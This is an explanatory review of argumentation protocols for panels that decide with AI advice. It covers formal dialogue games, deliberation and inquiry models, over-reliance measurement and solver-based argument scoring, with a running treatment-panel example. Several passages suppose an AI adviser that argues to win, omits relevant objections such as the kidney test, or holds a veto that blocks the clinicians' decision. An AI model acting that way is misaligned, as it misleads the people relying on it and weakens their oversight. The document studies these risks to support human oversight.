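# Argumentation protocols for group decisions with AI advice: what they do for human oversight

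## Argumentation protocols, AI advice and over-reliance: the basic ideas

An argumentation protocol is a set of rules for a discussion that must end in a decision. The rules set who may make a claim, ask for reasons, object or back down, in what order, and how the exchange determines the outcome. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, traces the subject to the Middle Ages and its modern form to two works by Charles Hamblin, published in 1970 and 1971. Computer scientists took it up from the early 1990s for legal reasoning, tutoring software and programs that must interact with one another.

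A more recent proposal is to run an AI system's advice through such a procedure, so that a group can use the advice without simply accepting it. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) call for systems that give their reasons as separate arguments, which people can challenge, and that change their recommendation when a challenge succeeds. Researchers call this contestability. It is meant to improve human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, question, override or stop an automated system's advice or action.

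### A panel with an AI adviser

A senior physician, a junior physician and a pharmacist must choose a treatment for a patient. An AI system has processed the patient's notes and recommends medication X. The recommendation is wrong because the patient's kidneys work too poorly to clear the drug. The pharmacist has seen the test result that shows this.

Suppose the panel only votes. The senior physician is busy and finds X plausible. The junior physician votes the same way. The pharmacist has doubts but assumes that the AI took the kidney test into account, and votes yes. The minutes show three votes for X, which look like three checks on the AI, although nobody checked its advice. If the pharmacist had voted no, X would still have won by two to one, and the other two might never have heard about the kidneys.

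A protocol would add some steps before the vote. Someone has to ask the AI for its reasons, which are that the symptoms match condition Y and that X works well against Y. Each clinician must then raise an objection or state for the record that they have none. This gives the pharmacist an obvious occasion to mention the test result. Once raised, the objection stays open until somebody answers it or the panel drops X. But if no one had seen the test result, the protocol could at best have prompted someone to look for it.

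### Arguments and moves

An argument is a claim together with the premises that back it. The AI makes two arguments, which follow an example in Vasileiou and colleagues. A1 is that the symptoms match condition Y, and A2 is that X works well against Y, so it will help this patient. The pharmacist's objection, A3, is that this patient's kidneys cannot clear X, so X would do harm.

One argument attacks another when it gives a reason to reject it. Prakken distinguishes two kinds of attack. A rebuttal gives a reason for the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting argument gives a reason why the premises, even if true, do not support the conclusion in the case at hand. In the review's running example, Olga argues that Paul's car is not safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that inflate without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers printed this but undercuts her argument by replying that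 they are poor sources on technical matters. A3 has elements of both kinds, since it gives a reason to think X would harm the patient and a reason why a drug that works well in general may not help here. An argument supports another when it gives a reason to accept it, as a good clinical trial of X against Y would for A2.

An argument graph shows arguments as points and the attacks and supports between them as arrows. In this one, an attack arrow runs from A3 to A2. If a newer test had shown healthy kidneys, someone could have added it as A4, with an attack on A3, and A2 would stand again. People can see this at a glance with four arguments. For larger graphs, they can use a rule, called a semantics, to compute which arguments stand; there are several to choose from.

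The graph does not show who said what, or when. A protocol also needs locutions, which are the permitted types of move, to capture this. Prakken lists the common ones: claim something, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract, and ask for another participant's opinion. A dialogue game is an exchange in which participants take turns making such moves under fixed rules. Each participant has a commitment store, a public record of what they have asserted and not withdrawn. When the AI recommends X, "give X" enters its store, and its two reasons are added once somebody asks why. Asking why commits the asker to nothing. If the senior physician concedes the kidney result, it enters her store as well, and anyone who reads the record can ask how she could still vote for X.

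Commitments need not match beliefs. Prakken gives the example of an accused person who publicly maintains their innocence while knowing they are guilty. Commitments are therefore convenient to use with language models, because people can hold a model to its earlier output without settling what it believes. But the record can't prove what people believe either, since a clinician may concede a point just to end the meeting.

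### Types of dialogue

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by their goals. They also include the quarrel, but the five types below are the ones that matter for software. The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) describes these five in much the same terms.

| Type | Goal | An instance on the treatment panel |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party gets an answer from another | The panel asks which trials tested X |
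| Inquiry | The parties work out an answer together | Do these symptoms amount to condition Y? |
| Persuasion | One party brings another round to its view | The AI defends X against the pharmacist |
| Deliberation | The parties decide together what to do | Which treatment should the patient get? |
| Negotiation | The parties bargain over something scarce | Two clinicians both want the last free bed |

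The panel mainly deliberates, but it will slip into the other types of dialogue. Prakken notes that people who are deliberating may disagree about the likely effects of a plan, and the talk then turns to persuasion. These shifts need watching when an AI takes part, because each type of dialogue rests on assumptions about the participants that may not hold for an AI.

*Interrogating the Black Box* (2021) points out that information-seeking is the only type in the classification in which one side knows more than the other from the start. The paper applies it to an auditor who questions an AI system about its compliance with a policy. It fits that case well but fits the panel badly, because if the clinicians treat the AI as the party that knows, the pharmacist's test result has no natural place in the conversation.

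Persuasion between two parties is a zero-sum game, in which one wins and the other loses. A system that plays to win has no reason to bring up A3, even if the kidney test is in the notes. Language models are also good at sounding right. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates on British politics under a version of Prakken's rules, with 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models. Crowd workers who compared excerpts ranked all nine set-ups above every student. In the formal results, however, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. I would not give the formal ranking much weight, because participants decided for themselves when they had lost, so it partly measures how readily each one gives in.

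Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, see inquiry as the better model. In an inquiry, the parties build arguments together and may attack their own, because they aim to get at the truth. Inquiry is formally attractive because it guarantees that a claim stands at the end exactly when the pooled information justifies it. The guarantee assumes that the participants are honest and make every relevant move the protocol allows. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues find this reasonable for parties with a shared goal, but it is a lot to ask of a language model or of three clinicians at the end of a shift.

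### Counting over-reliance

Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. All three terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is separate from reliance. For example, a clinician may distrust a system and follow it anyway to save time.

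Suppose the panel decides whether to give a drug in each of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80.

| | Panel follows the AI | Panel overrides the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 (appropriate) | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| AI wrong | 15 (over-reliance) | 5 (appropriate) | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The panel gets 72 + 5 = 77 cases right, while the AI alone would get 80. By overriding the AI, the clinicians correct five of its errors but replace eight of its correct answers with wrong ones. They under-rely on the AI in 10% of the cases where it is right and over-rely on it in 75% of the cases where it is wrong.

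The panel agreed with the AI 87 times, but that count alone is a poor measure of how well it decided. A panel with 87 agreements could score anywhere from 67 to 93. It would score 93 if it followed all 80 right answers and only seven wrong ones, and 67 if it followed all 20 wrong answers and 67 right ones. More agreement can also raise or lower the score. Five more agreements would raise this panel's score from 77 to 82 if they all fell on right advice, and lower it to 72 if they all fell on wrong advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which agreement does not measure.

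The final score also doesn't measure oversight. If the clinicians followed the AI every time, they would score 80, three better than before, with no oversight left. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore splits the loss into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and the other from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The benchmark is an ideal panel that can spot every error. If that panel still had to agree with the AI in 87 cases, it would score only 93, so seven of the clinicians' 23 errors come from following the AI too often. The other 16 come from poor discrimination, and a protocol would have to reduce this larger loss.

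In some of the 15 cases, the clinicians might have made the same mistake without any AI. To account for this, researchers record a first answer before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this sequence. Advice given in conversation is harder to score, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, because people may accept one part and reject another. A panel might accept A1, reject A2 and still prescribe X for some other reason. In the cleanest tests, researchers plant known errors in the advice and count the final decisions.

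Physicians do follow errors planted in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The group offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better unaided.

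Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

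It is also not unusual for a team to score below its AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone did better than the person alone. The article reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA that predicts a growing role for autonomous AI, and two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI. The meta-analysis is separate work and does not depend on them.

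### Two opposed expectations

On one view, requiring a group to give reasons and raise challenges exposes bad advice. A wrong recommendation usually results from a false premise or a missing fact, and a group that has to go through the reasons one by one is more likely to find it. The procedure also brings out what only one member knows. If this is right, the number of wrong AI answers that the panel follows should fall from 15, while the number of right ones it follows should stay at 72. If the 15 fell to eight, for example, the score would rise from 77 to 84, and agreement with the AI would drop from 87 to 80.

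*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some support for this view. The trial tested 72 physicians with advice that again contained planted errors. Physicians who saw accuracy cues beside the advice, including a traffic light based on the ratings of three other models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The trial involved no argumentation, so it supports only the broader idea that the information shown with advice can change how well people use it.

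The opposite expectation is that an orderly procedure makes bad advice seem more authoritative. An AI can answer each objection fluently before a tired panel thinks of the next one, and a record full of reasons looks like scrutiny even if nobody weighed them. The panel might then follow 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement would rise to 96 and the score to 80, which a hospital could easily report as a success, even though over-reliance would have risen from 75% to 90%.

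Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found such a pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices in an experiment. The AI combined one assessment from photographs with another from technical specifications, and some participants could see both. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who could see the assessments agree followed the AI's advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing them conflict had no effect. This suggests that displaying an AI's reasons may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. However, participants could not question the AI, which an argumentation protocol would allow.

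The second expectation also concerns power. Somebody has to decide who speaks first, what counts as an answer to an objection, and when the discussion closes. Vasileiou and colleagues say their own proposal leaves open who starts the dialogue, how disagreements get resolved and when it ends. Whoever settles these points can use procedural manipulation, which means changing a decision by controlling or exploiting the rules, order, record or timing of the discussion. On the treatment panel, a chair who wants X need only call the vote before the pharmacist's turn, and the minutes will show that the AI gave its reasons and nobody objected.

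## Rules for a joint decision: formal dialogue games

Formal dialogue games set the rules of a discussion in advance, precisely enough for a computer to enforce them. For example, the rules can determine whether a chair may call the vote before the pharmacist's turn. Researchers wrote most of these games for software agents, but the same rules could govern a panel of people with an AI. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes dialogue games as a basis for questioning AI agents about what they did, why they did it, and what would have happened under different conditions.

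### The parts of a dialogue game

Prakken describes dialogue games through a set of common parts.

| Part | What it settles | On the treatment panel |
|---|---|---|
| Topic language | What participants can talk about | Symptoms, drugs, test results |
| Locutions | Which types of move exist | Claim, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract |
| Protocol | Which moves are allowed at each point | Once the AI claims "give X", anyone may ask why |
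| Effect rules | How a move changes the commitment stores | "Give X" enters the AI's store |
| Turn-taking | Who may move next | The pharmacist speaks after the AI |
| Termination | When the dialogue is over | Everybody has passed |
| Outcome rules | What the finished dialogue decides | X, another drug or no decision |

Mathematically, the protocol is a function that takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. The function may also take a context, which is knowledge that all participants must accept throughout, such as the relevant laws in a legal dispute. Nobody can challenge the context, so its contents matter for oversight. If a hospital put the AI's summary of the patient's notes in the context, the pharmacist could not dispute a mistake in the summary.

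In most games, each type of move has a few typical replies. Participants can respond to a claim with a why-question, an opposing claim or a concession. They answer a why-question by giving reasons or retracting the claim, and others can then question or concede each reason. Robinson and colleagues built these reply rules into their debating system. A fixed program looks up which types of reply the rules permit, and a language model writes three candidate sentences for each type. Such a system can guarantee that a reply has the right form, but the rules don't check whether it is true.

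Small differences in the effect rules can shift the burden from one participant to another. In J. D. Mackenzie's two-party game of 1979, a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it, on the principle that silence implies consent. If a panel adopted this rule, "give X" would enter all three clinicians' stores as soon as the AI recommended it, and the pharmacist would have to challenge it to return to having no position.

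A dialogue may never end, because a participant can ask why p, hear that q, ask why q, and carry on indefinitely. Prakken notes that one can generally prove termination only if the premises must come from the context or from the participants' own beliefs. A human panel would need some other stopping rule, and whoever applies that rule can use it to cut off a good question.

Some designers also want sincerity rules, such as one that lets participants claim only what their own beliefs support. Others leave such rules out of the protocol so that anyone can check from the public record whether a move was legal. Only the second approach is practical with a language model, because nobody on the panel can inspect what it believes. That approach also leaves participants' strategies for choosing among legal moves outside the rules.

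### Eight stages of deliberation

Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, presented what they describe as the first formal model of a general deliberation dialogue. McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) published a journal version, *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*. The treatment panel could go through the model's eight stages as follows.

| Stage | What participants do | On the treatment panel |
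|---|---|---|
| Open | Raise a question about what to do | The senior physician asks how to treat the patient, and the others and the AI join |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, facts and criteria | They add the symptoms and name safety as a criterion |
| Propose | Suggest possible actions | The AI proposes X |
| Consider | Evaluate the proposals | The pharmacist asserts that X is unsafe, given the kidney test |
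| Revise | Change proposals or goals, check facts | The junior physician proposes drug Z instead |
| Recommend | Put one action to the group | The senior physician puts Z forward, and everybody accepts |
| Confirm | Accept the action a second time | All four participants repeat their acceptance |
| Close | Leave the dialogue | The participants withdraw |

Participants may move between the stages in any order and return to them several times, with a few restrictions. Open comes first and happens once. Participants must go through Inform at least once before they propose anything, and through Propose at least once before they consider, revise, recommend or confirm. Confirm can only follow Recommend, and a successful Confirm must lead to Close. Hitchcock and colleagues wanted objections to lead people to improve proposals, as well as to accept or reject them. In their example about health risks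 from mobile phones, one participant proposes banning sales, another objects to the cost, and the first responds by proposing limits on use.

The model depends on the difference between proposing and asserting. A participant who proposes something only offers it for consideration, while one who asserts it becomes committed to it. Participants may state a preference between two actions only after somebody has evaluated both, so that others can dispute the grounds. A participant calls for a decision with a "move" locution, asking everyone to declare whether they support an action. Participants can retract assertions, preferences and calls for a decision.

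Hitchcock and colleagues assume that nobody arrives with a fixed position on what to do. They also expect participants to share what they know, since the best option may be one that no participant could justify alone. An AI that opens with a finished recommendation does not fit these assumptions well. In TRAINS, an earlier system, a computer and a human rail-freight scheduler each brought their own plan, and Hitchcock and colleagues class their conversation as closer to two-way persuasion than to deliberation. The panel could come closer to deliberation by collecting facts and criteria from the clinicians before the AI names a drug.

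### Where a clinician can intervene

Any participant can demand that another justify an assertion. The other must then either retract it or try to persuade the questioner in a persuasion dialogue embedded in the main one. No other locution requires a response. The physicians could therefore ignore the pharmacist's assertion about the kidneys without breaking a rule, but the AI would have to respond if asked to justify one of its own assertions.

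The AI can delay answering the request by proposing X without asserting it, because a proposal creates no commitment to justify. But every participant must assert X at the Confirm stage, so the pharmacist should withhold her own acceptance until the AI has asserted X and answered her. Once everybody has confirmed, the dialogue must end, and she could only raise the matter again by opening a new one. A hospital could close this gap by requiring reasons at the start. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) has such a rule, under which the opening participant must present the facts, conclusions, recommendations and concerns in that order.

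The pharmacist's stronger power is that she can block X by doing nothing, because the model requires unanimity and, unlike under Mackenzie's rule, silence does not count as acceptance. However, one mistaken clinician can also block a correct recommendation, which would add to the panel's under-reliance. Hitchcock and colleagues mention majority voting as a possible extension, but the pharmacist would then lose her veto and keep only the right to demand reasons.

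Unanimity also gives the AI a veto. If the three clinicians agree on Z and the AI never accepts it, the group has no decision. A veto makes sense among software agents of equal standing, which the game was designed for, but it is incompatible with human oversight. A panel that adopts these rules should let the AI propose and answer questions but leave it out of the Recommend and Confirm counts.

Unlike acceptance, closure depends on how many participants want to continue. The dialogue stays open only while at least two do, so the pharmacist cannot keep it open alone. If the others leave before Confirm, the panel has made no decision, and the result depends on what the hospital does then. If it follows the AI by default, the two physicians can get X for the patient by leaving.

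The pharmacist can return to an earlier stage without anyone's permission at any time before the final confirmation. She can introduce a new fact or propose another drug even after the AI has called for a decision, but she cannot make the others discuss it.

### Keeping unanswered objections open

In *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues deal with ignored objections by giving each proposal a status that is updated during the dialogue. They adapt Prakken's rules for persuasion, in which each reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Participants attack by asking why, rejecting or giving a counterargument, and surrender by conceding or retracting. All the replies to a proposal form a tree with the proposal at its root.

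A move is "in" if every participant has surrendered to it, or if no attack on it is in. Otherwise it is "out". When the AI proposes X, X is in. The pharmacist asks why, and her unanswered question puts X out. The AI answers that X works well against the patient's condition, which brings X back in. She then argues that the patient's kidneys cannot clear the drug, and X is out again until somebody defeats that argument. Unlike in the eight-stage game, she can question the proposal itself without waiting for the AI to assert anything.

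At the end, the framework sorts the proposals into three groups. Proposals that are in are "justifiable", those that their proposer has dropped are "invalid", and the rest are "defensible". Kok and colleagues explain that justifiable proposals are ones that participants questioned and successfully defended, but their formal definition also includes proposals that nobody attacked, since no attack on them is in. If a panel approved everything without question, the AI's recommendation would therefore get the best status. A hospital could fix this by granting that status only to proposals that someone has challenged at least once.

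The status is also not binding. Kok and colleagues leave the final choice to an authority, a vote or a formula that combines preferences. The panel could still vote for X while the kidney objection stands, but the record would show that it did so.

To keep the discussion on topic, the framework can require every attack to change the status of the proposal. Under this strict rule, once the kidney argument has put X out, the junior physician cannot add that X also interacts with another of the patient's drugs. A weaker version lets participants add further grounds. In the paper's example, three agents are choosing a restaurant, and one defends a bistro for its steaks. Another adds that the seafood is great, which the strict rule would forbid. When somebody points out that the bistro no longer serves steak, the seafood argument keeps the proposal in. The weaker rule seems safer for a medical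 panel, because the drug interaction would still count against X if the kidney argument failed.

The dialogue ends when consecutive passes outnumber participants by one, so three clinicians and the AI need five passes. Any one clinician, or the AI, can therefore keep it open for as long as they have a legal move. Kok and colleagues acknowledge that an aggressive participant could question everything. A language model could do this for much longer than a clinician.

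### What inquiry dialogues guarantee

Neither framework guarantees that a good argument will emerge. In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter prove a guarantee for a narrower task, in which two cooperative agents try to establish whether a claim holds. Each agent has a finite set of beliefs, which are facts and rules, and each belief has a preference level, with 1 the most preferred. An argument is only as strong as its weakest belief. A counterargument defeats an argument if it is at least as strong as the part it attacks. The agents arrange arguments and counterarguments in a tree, where an argument is undefeated if every counterargument below it is defeated.

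Black and Hunter illustrate this with a patient who may need a mammogram. They warn readers not to rely on the medicine.

| Agent | Belief | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | The patient has breast pain | 1 |
| Patient's agent | The pain does not follow a cycle | 1 |
| Patient's agent | The patient is pregnant | 2 |
| Surgeon's agent | Breast pain that follows no cycle calls for a mammogram | 3 |
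| Surgeon's agent | Pregnancy rules out a mammogram | 1 |

Neither agent alone can build an argument for or against the mammogram, because one has the facts and the other has the rules. Together they build both arguments in 17 moves. The weakest belief is at level 3 in the argument for the mammogram and at level 2 in the argument against it. A lower level is stronger, so the argument against wins, and the dialogue returns no argument for a mammogram.

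In the general result, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two agents' beliefs, and A is the first argument that either agent asserts for the claim.

- Soundness: if the finished dialogue returns A, then A is undefeated in the tree built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, the two sets of beliefs pooled together.
- Completeness: if A is undefeated in the tree built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂, then the finished dialogue returns A.

Black and Hunter also prove that the dialogue always finishes. The two agents therefore reach the same verdict on A as a single reasoner who held all their beliefs, without having to disclose beliefs irrelevant to the claim. The verdict applies only to A, so if A is defeated, the dialogue returns nothing, even if a different argument for the same claim would have survived.

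The theorem compares the dialogue with the agents' beliefs, which may be false. If the patient's record wrongly said she was pregnant, the dialogue would still reject the mammogram, and it would still be sound and complete. If everybody on the treatment panel relied on an old test that showed healthy kidneys, a perfect inquiry would support X. The preference levels can cause the same problem. If somebody ranked the AI's belief that X suits this patient above the laboratory result, the dialogue would follow that ranking, and the kidney argument could not defeat the argument for X.

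The guarantee also fails if someone withholds a belief. If the patient's agent never mentions the pregnancy, the surgeon's agent has a rule but no fact to apply it to, and the dialogue recommends the mammogram. The patient's agent has still followed the protocol, because a participant may always move to close. The theorem requires agents to follow a strategy that Black and Hunter call exhaustive. Each agent must assert every relevant argument it can build before it moves to close, and must never assert one that it cannot build from its own beliefs and the other's public commitments. A chair can check from the minutes whether the participants followed the protocol, but not whether the AI left something out.

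Black and Hunter see the exhaustive strategy as the main difference between their system and Prakken's persuasion game, which produces similar exchanges. A language model could therefore follow the rules of an inquiry and still argue to win.

Pooling beliefs also treats the two agents as equally expert. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant. In that case, the better benchmark might be what the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. The same worry applies to an AI that misreads the notes, since its invented facts would be pooled with the pharmacist's real ones.

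### Simulated deliberation

Proofs of this kind need strong assumptions, so some researchers have turned to simulation. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black and Bentley, 2011) tests whether two artificial agents choose better actions when they exchange arguments. The agents share a goal but rank values differently. *Arguing from similar positions* (Murphy, Black and Luck, 2016), a later study of the same system, gives the example of two agents who want to get to a park. One argument is that they should cycle because it promotes well-being, and another is that they should not drive because it harms the environment. An agent finds an action agreeable if at least one argument for it survives, given the arguments the agent knows and its own ranking of values.

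Black and Bentley generated random problems with two to ten actions, two to ten values and varying numbers of arguments. They split the arguments randomly and equally between two agents and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times, for about 1.8 million runs in total. In the dialogue, the agents took turns to assert an argument, agree to an action or pass. The dialogue succeeded when both agreed to the same action in consecutive moves and failed when both passed in consecutive moves. Black and Bentley compared it with a simple consensus procedure, which looked for actions that both agents found agreeable before exchanging any arguments.

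Black and Bentley scored outcomes by whether the agents would have found the chosen action agreeable if they had known all the arguments. An action scored 3 if both agents would have, 2 if only one would have, and 1 if neither would have. A failure to agree scored 0.

The dialogue did much better than the consensus procedure, which failed in more than half of the runs. Up to 90% of dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings. The consensus procedure scored higher in fewer than 3% of runs. Successful dialogues were also more likely than successful consensuses to end in an action that both agents would have accepted with full information. The advantage was smaller when there were only two actions, which is roughly the situation of a panel that only has to accept or reject an AI's recommendation. With two actions, the methods tied more often than the dialogue won.

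The scoring favours the dialogue in two ways. When the consensus procedure found several actions, Black and Bentley gave it the score of the worst one, because the procedure had no way to choose among them. They also gave a point to any agreement, even on an action that neither agent would have accepted with full information. A panel about to prescribe the wrong drug would do better to reach no agreement. When more than about 80% of all possible arguments were present, an agreement reached by either method was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full information. With only two values, the threshold was about 95%. The agents' strategy probably contributes, since they agree as soon as they can and may never receive the arguments that would have led them to reject the action.

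It is also unclear how much of the gain came from arguing. In *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, Kok, Meyer and colleagues (2012) ran 1,000 scenarios with more realistic arguments. Agents that argued reached outcomes with an average shared utility of about 10, against about 5 for agents that could only propose and reject, but they needed about 26 moves instead of 14. A third group, which proposed every option it knew and never rejected any, did about as well as the agents that argued. The agents that could only propose and reject had often rejected every option and ended with none, so much of the benefit of arguing may have been that it kept options available. Kok and colleagues point out that the arguments still left a useful record of which proposals were clearly wrong.

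Murphy and colleagues dropped the assumption that the two agents start with entirely different arguments. They found that the more similar the starting arguments were, the less often the agents agreed, although they had expected overlap to help. When two agents know exactly the same arguments, neither can tell the other anything new, so the exchange cannot change either one's mind. Clinicians and an AI that have read the same notes may be closer to this case than to Black and Bentley's.

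None of these simulations can measure over-reliance. The agents judge actions by their own values, so there is no correct answer, and neither agent is an adviser the other might defer to. They also weigh every argument they receive and change their positions whenever the rules of argument require it. Black and Bentley doubt whether their random problems resemble any real setting, and ask, for example, whether arguments against an action are as common as arguments for it. Simulations can show the effects of a procedure when everybody follows it perfectly. Even then, agents that agree at the first opportunity can miss decisive arguments. A panel could guard against this by holding a round of objections before anyone may agree, though artificial agents cannot show whether clinicians would use that round to object.

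## Computing a verdict from arguments that people can challenge

Once a panel has gathered its arguments, a program called a solver can work out what follows from them by applying a semantics to the argument graph. The calculation gives the same result every time, and anyone can repeat it. Several research groups now pair solvers with language models. The model writes the arguments, the solver computes the verdict, and people can edit the graph and run the calculation again.

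### Which arguments stand

Much of this work builds on abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and used only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A group of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded semantics, a cautious rule, first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this step until there are no more to add.

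The treatment panel can do this by hand. As before, the pharmacist's kidney objection (A3) attacks the AI's argument for X (A2), and a newer test showing healthy kidneys (A4) attacks A3.

| Step | Accepted so far | What the accepted arguments defend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A4, which has no attackers |
| 2 | A4 | A4, and A2, because A4 attacks its only attacker |
| 3 | A2 and A4 | A2 and A4, so the calculation stops |

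The result, {A2, A4}, is called the grounded extension. A3 is rejected because A4, an accepted argument, attacks it. Without A4, the calculation would start by accepting A3 and would then reject A2.

The choice of semantics matters when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the two kidney tests contradict each other and nobody knows which is right, so that A3 and A4 attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded semantics accepts none of them. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) also describes the preferred semantics, which is less cautious. It selects sets of arguments that have no internal attacks, defend all their members, and cannot be enlarged without breaking these conditions. In this case the sets are {A2, A4} and {A3}. A sceptical user accepts only arguments that belong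 to both sets, which again leaves nothing. A credulous user accepts any argument that belongs to at least one, including A2. A hospital that adopted the credulous reading would therefore accept the AI's argument on the basis of a disputed test.

### Arguments with strengths

In Dung's graphs, any unanswered attack defeats an argument, so mild nausea would rule out a drug as surely as kidney failure. Quantitative bipolar argument graphs avoid this by adding support links and numbers. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before considering the other arguments. The solver then computes a final strength from the base score and the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.

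The systems described below mostly use a semantics called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. For an argument with base score b, attackers of strength a₁, a₂ and so on, and supporters of strength s₁, s₂ and so on, the solver computes:

- Combined attack: a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, or 0 if there are no attackers.
- Combined support: s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, or 0 if there are no supporters.
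- Final strength if s is at least a: b + (1 − b)(s − a).
- Final strength if a is greater than s: b − b(a − s).

Suppose that "give X" has a base score of 0.5. One supporting argument, that X works well against Y, has a strength of 0.8. One attacking argument, that X has unpleasant side effects, has a strength of 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the final strength of "give X" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

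The pharmacist now adds the kidney objection with a strength of 0.5. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the support, and "give X" falls back to 0.5. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) accept a claim only if its strength is above 0.5. Under that rule, the pharmacist's objection overturns the recommendation.

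### Who sets the base scores

If the objection had scored 0.4 instead of 0.5, the final strength would have been 0.52 and the recommendation would still have been to give X. Whoever scores the pharmacist's objection can therefore decide the outcome. In the systems below, a language model sets the initial scores. Freedman and colleagues ask the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. They concede that these scores are quite subjective and judge them only by whether the final verdicts are accurate.

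The base score of the recommendation itself matters even more. Suppose the model assigns "give X" a base score of 0.7. The recommendation then starts at 0.76, and the pharmacist's objection lowers it only to 0.7. Even if she raised the strength of her objection to 1, meaning that the drug is certainly unsuitable, the score would be 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the recommendation would still pass.

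She could get a different result by attacking the supporting argument instead. An attacker of strength 1 would reduce that argument from 0.8 to 0, and "give X" would fall to 0.28. So the same fact, with the same score, may or may not defeat the recommendation, depending on which argument she attacks. A panel that used DF-QuAD would need to know this, or adopt a rule that certain objections automatically exclude a drug.

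Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD satisfies two contestability properties. Adding an argument against a claim, or raising the base score of an existing one, never increases the claim's strength, and doing the same with an argument in favour never decreases it. A challenge therefore cannot move the claim's strength in the wrong direction, but it may have no effect. Once one attacker has a strength of 1, for example, further attackers change nothing. Another semantics, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of both properties that guarantee a change in strength, but the change may be too small to alter the verdict.

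### Language models that write the arguments

Freedman and colleagues call their design an argumentative language model. Given a claim, the model writes one argument for it and one against. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those. The model scores the arguments, and the solver computes the verdict.

They tested the design on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, which they adapted from existing benchmarks on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical exams. The table shows the share of claims that GPT-4o mini, one of the models they tested, classified correctly. The last two rows are for the version with two arguments.

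| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 79% | 74% | 71% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| Arguments, with the claim's base score fixed at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Arguments, with the claim's base score set by the model | 81% | 74% | 71% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that the design performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and is easier to explain. But the table shows that accuracy drops when the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone decide the verdict. When the model scores the claim as well, accuracy recovers to roughly what the model achieves with a confidence score and no arguments. For this model, much of the accuracy seems to come from its score for the claim, which the graph does not explain.

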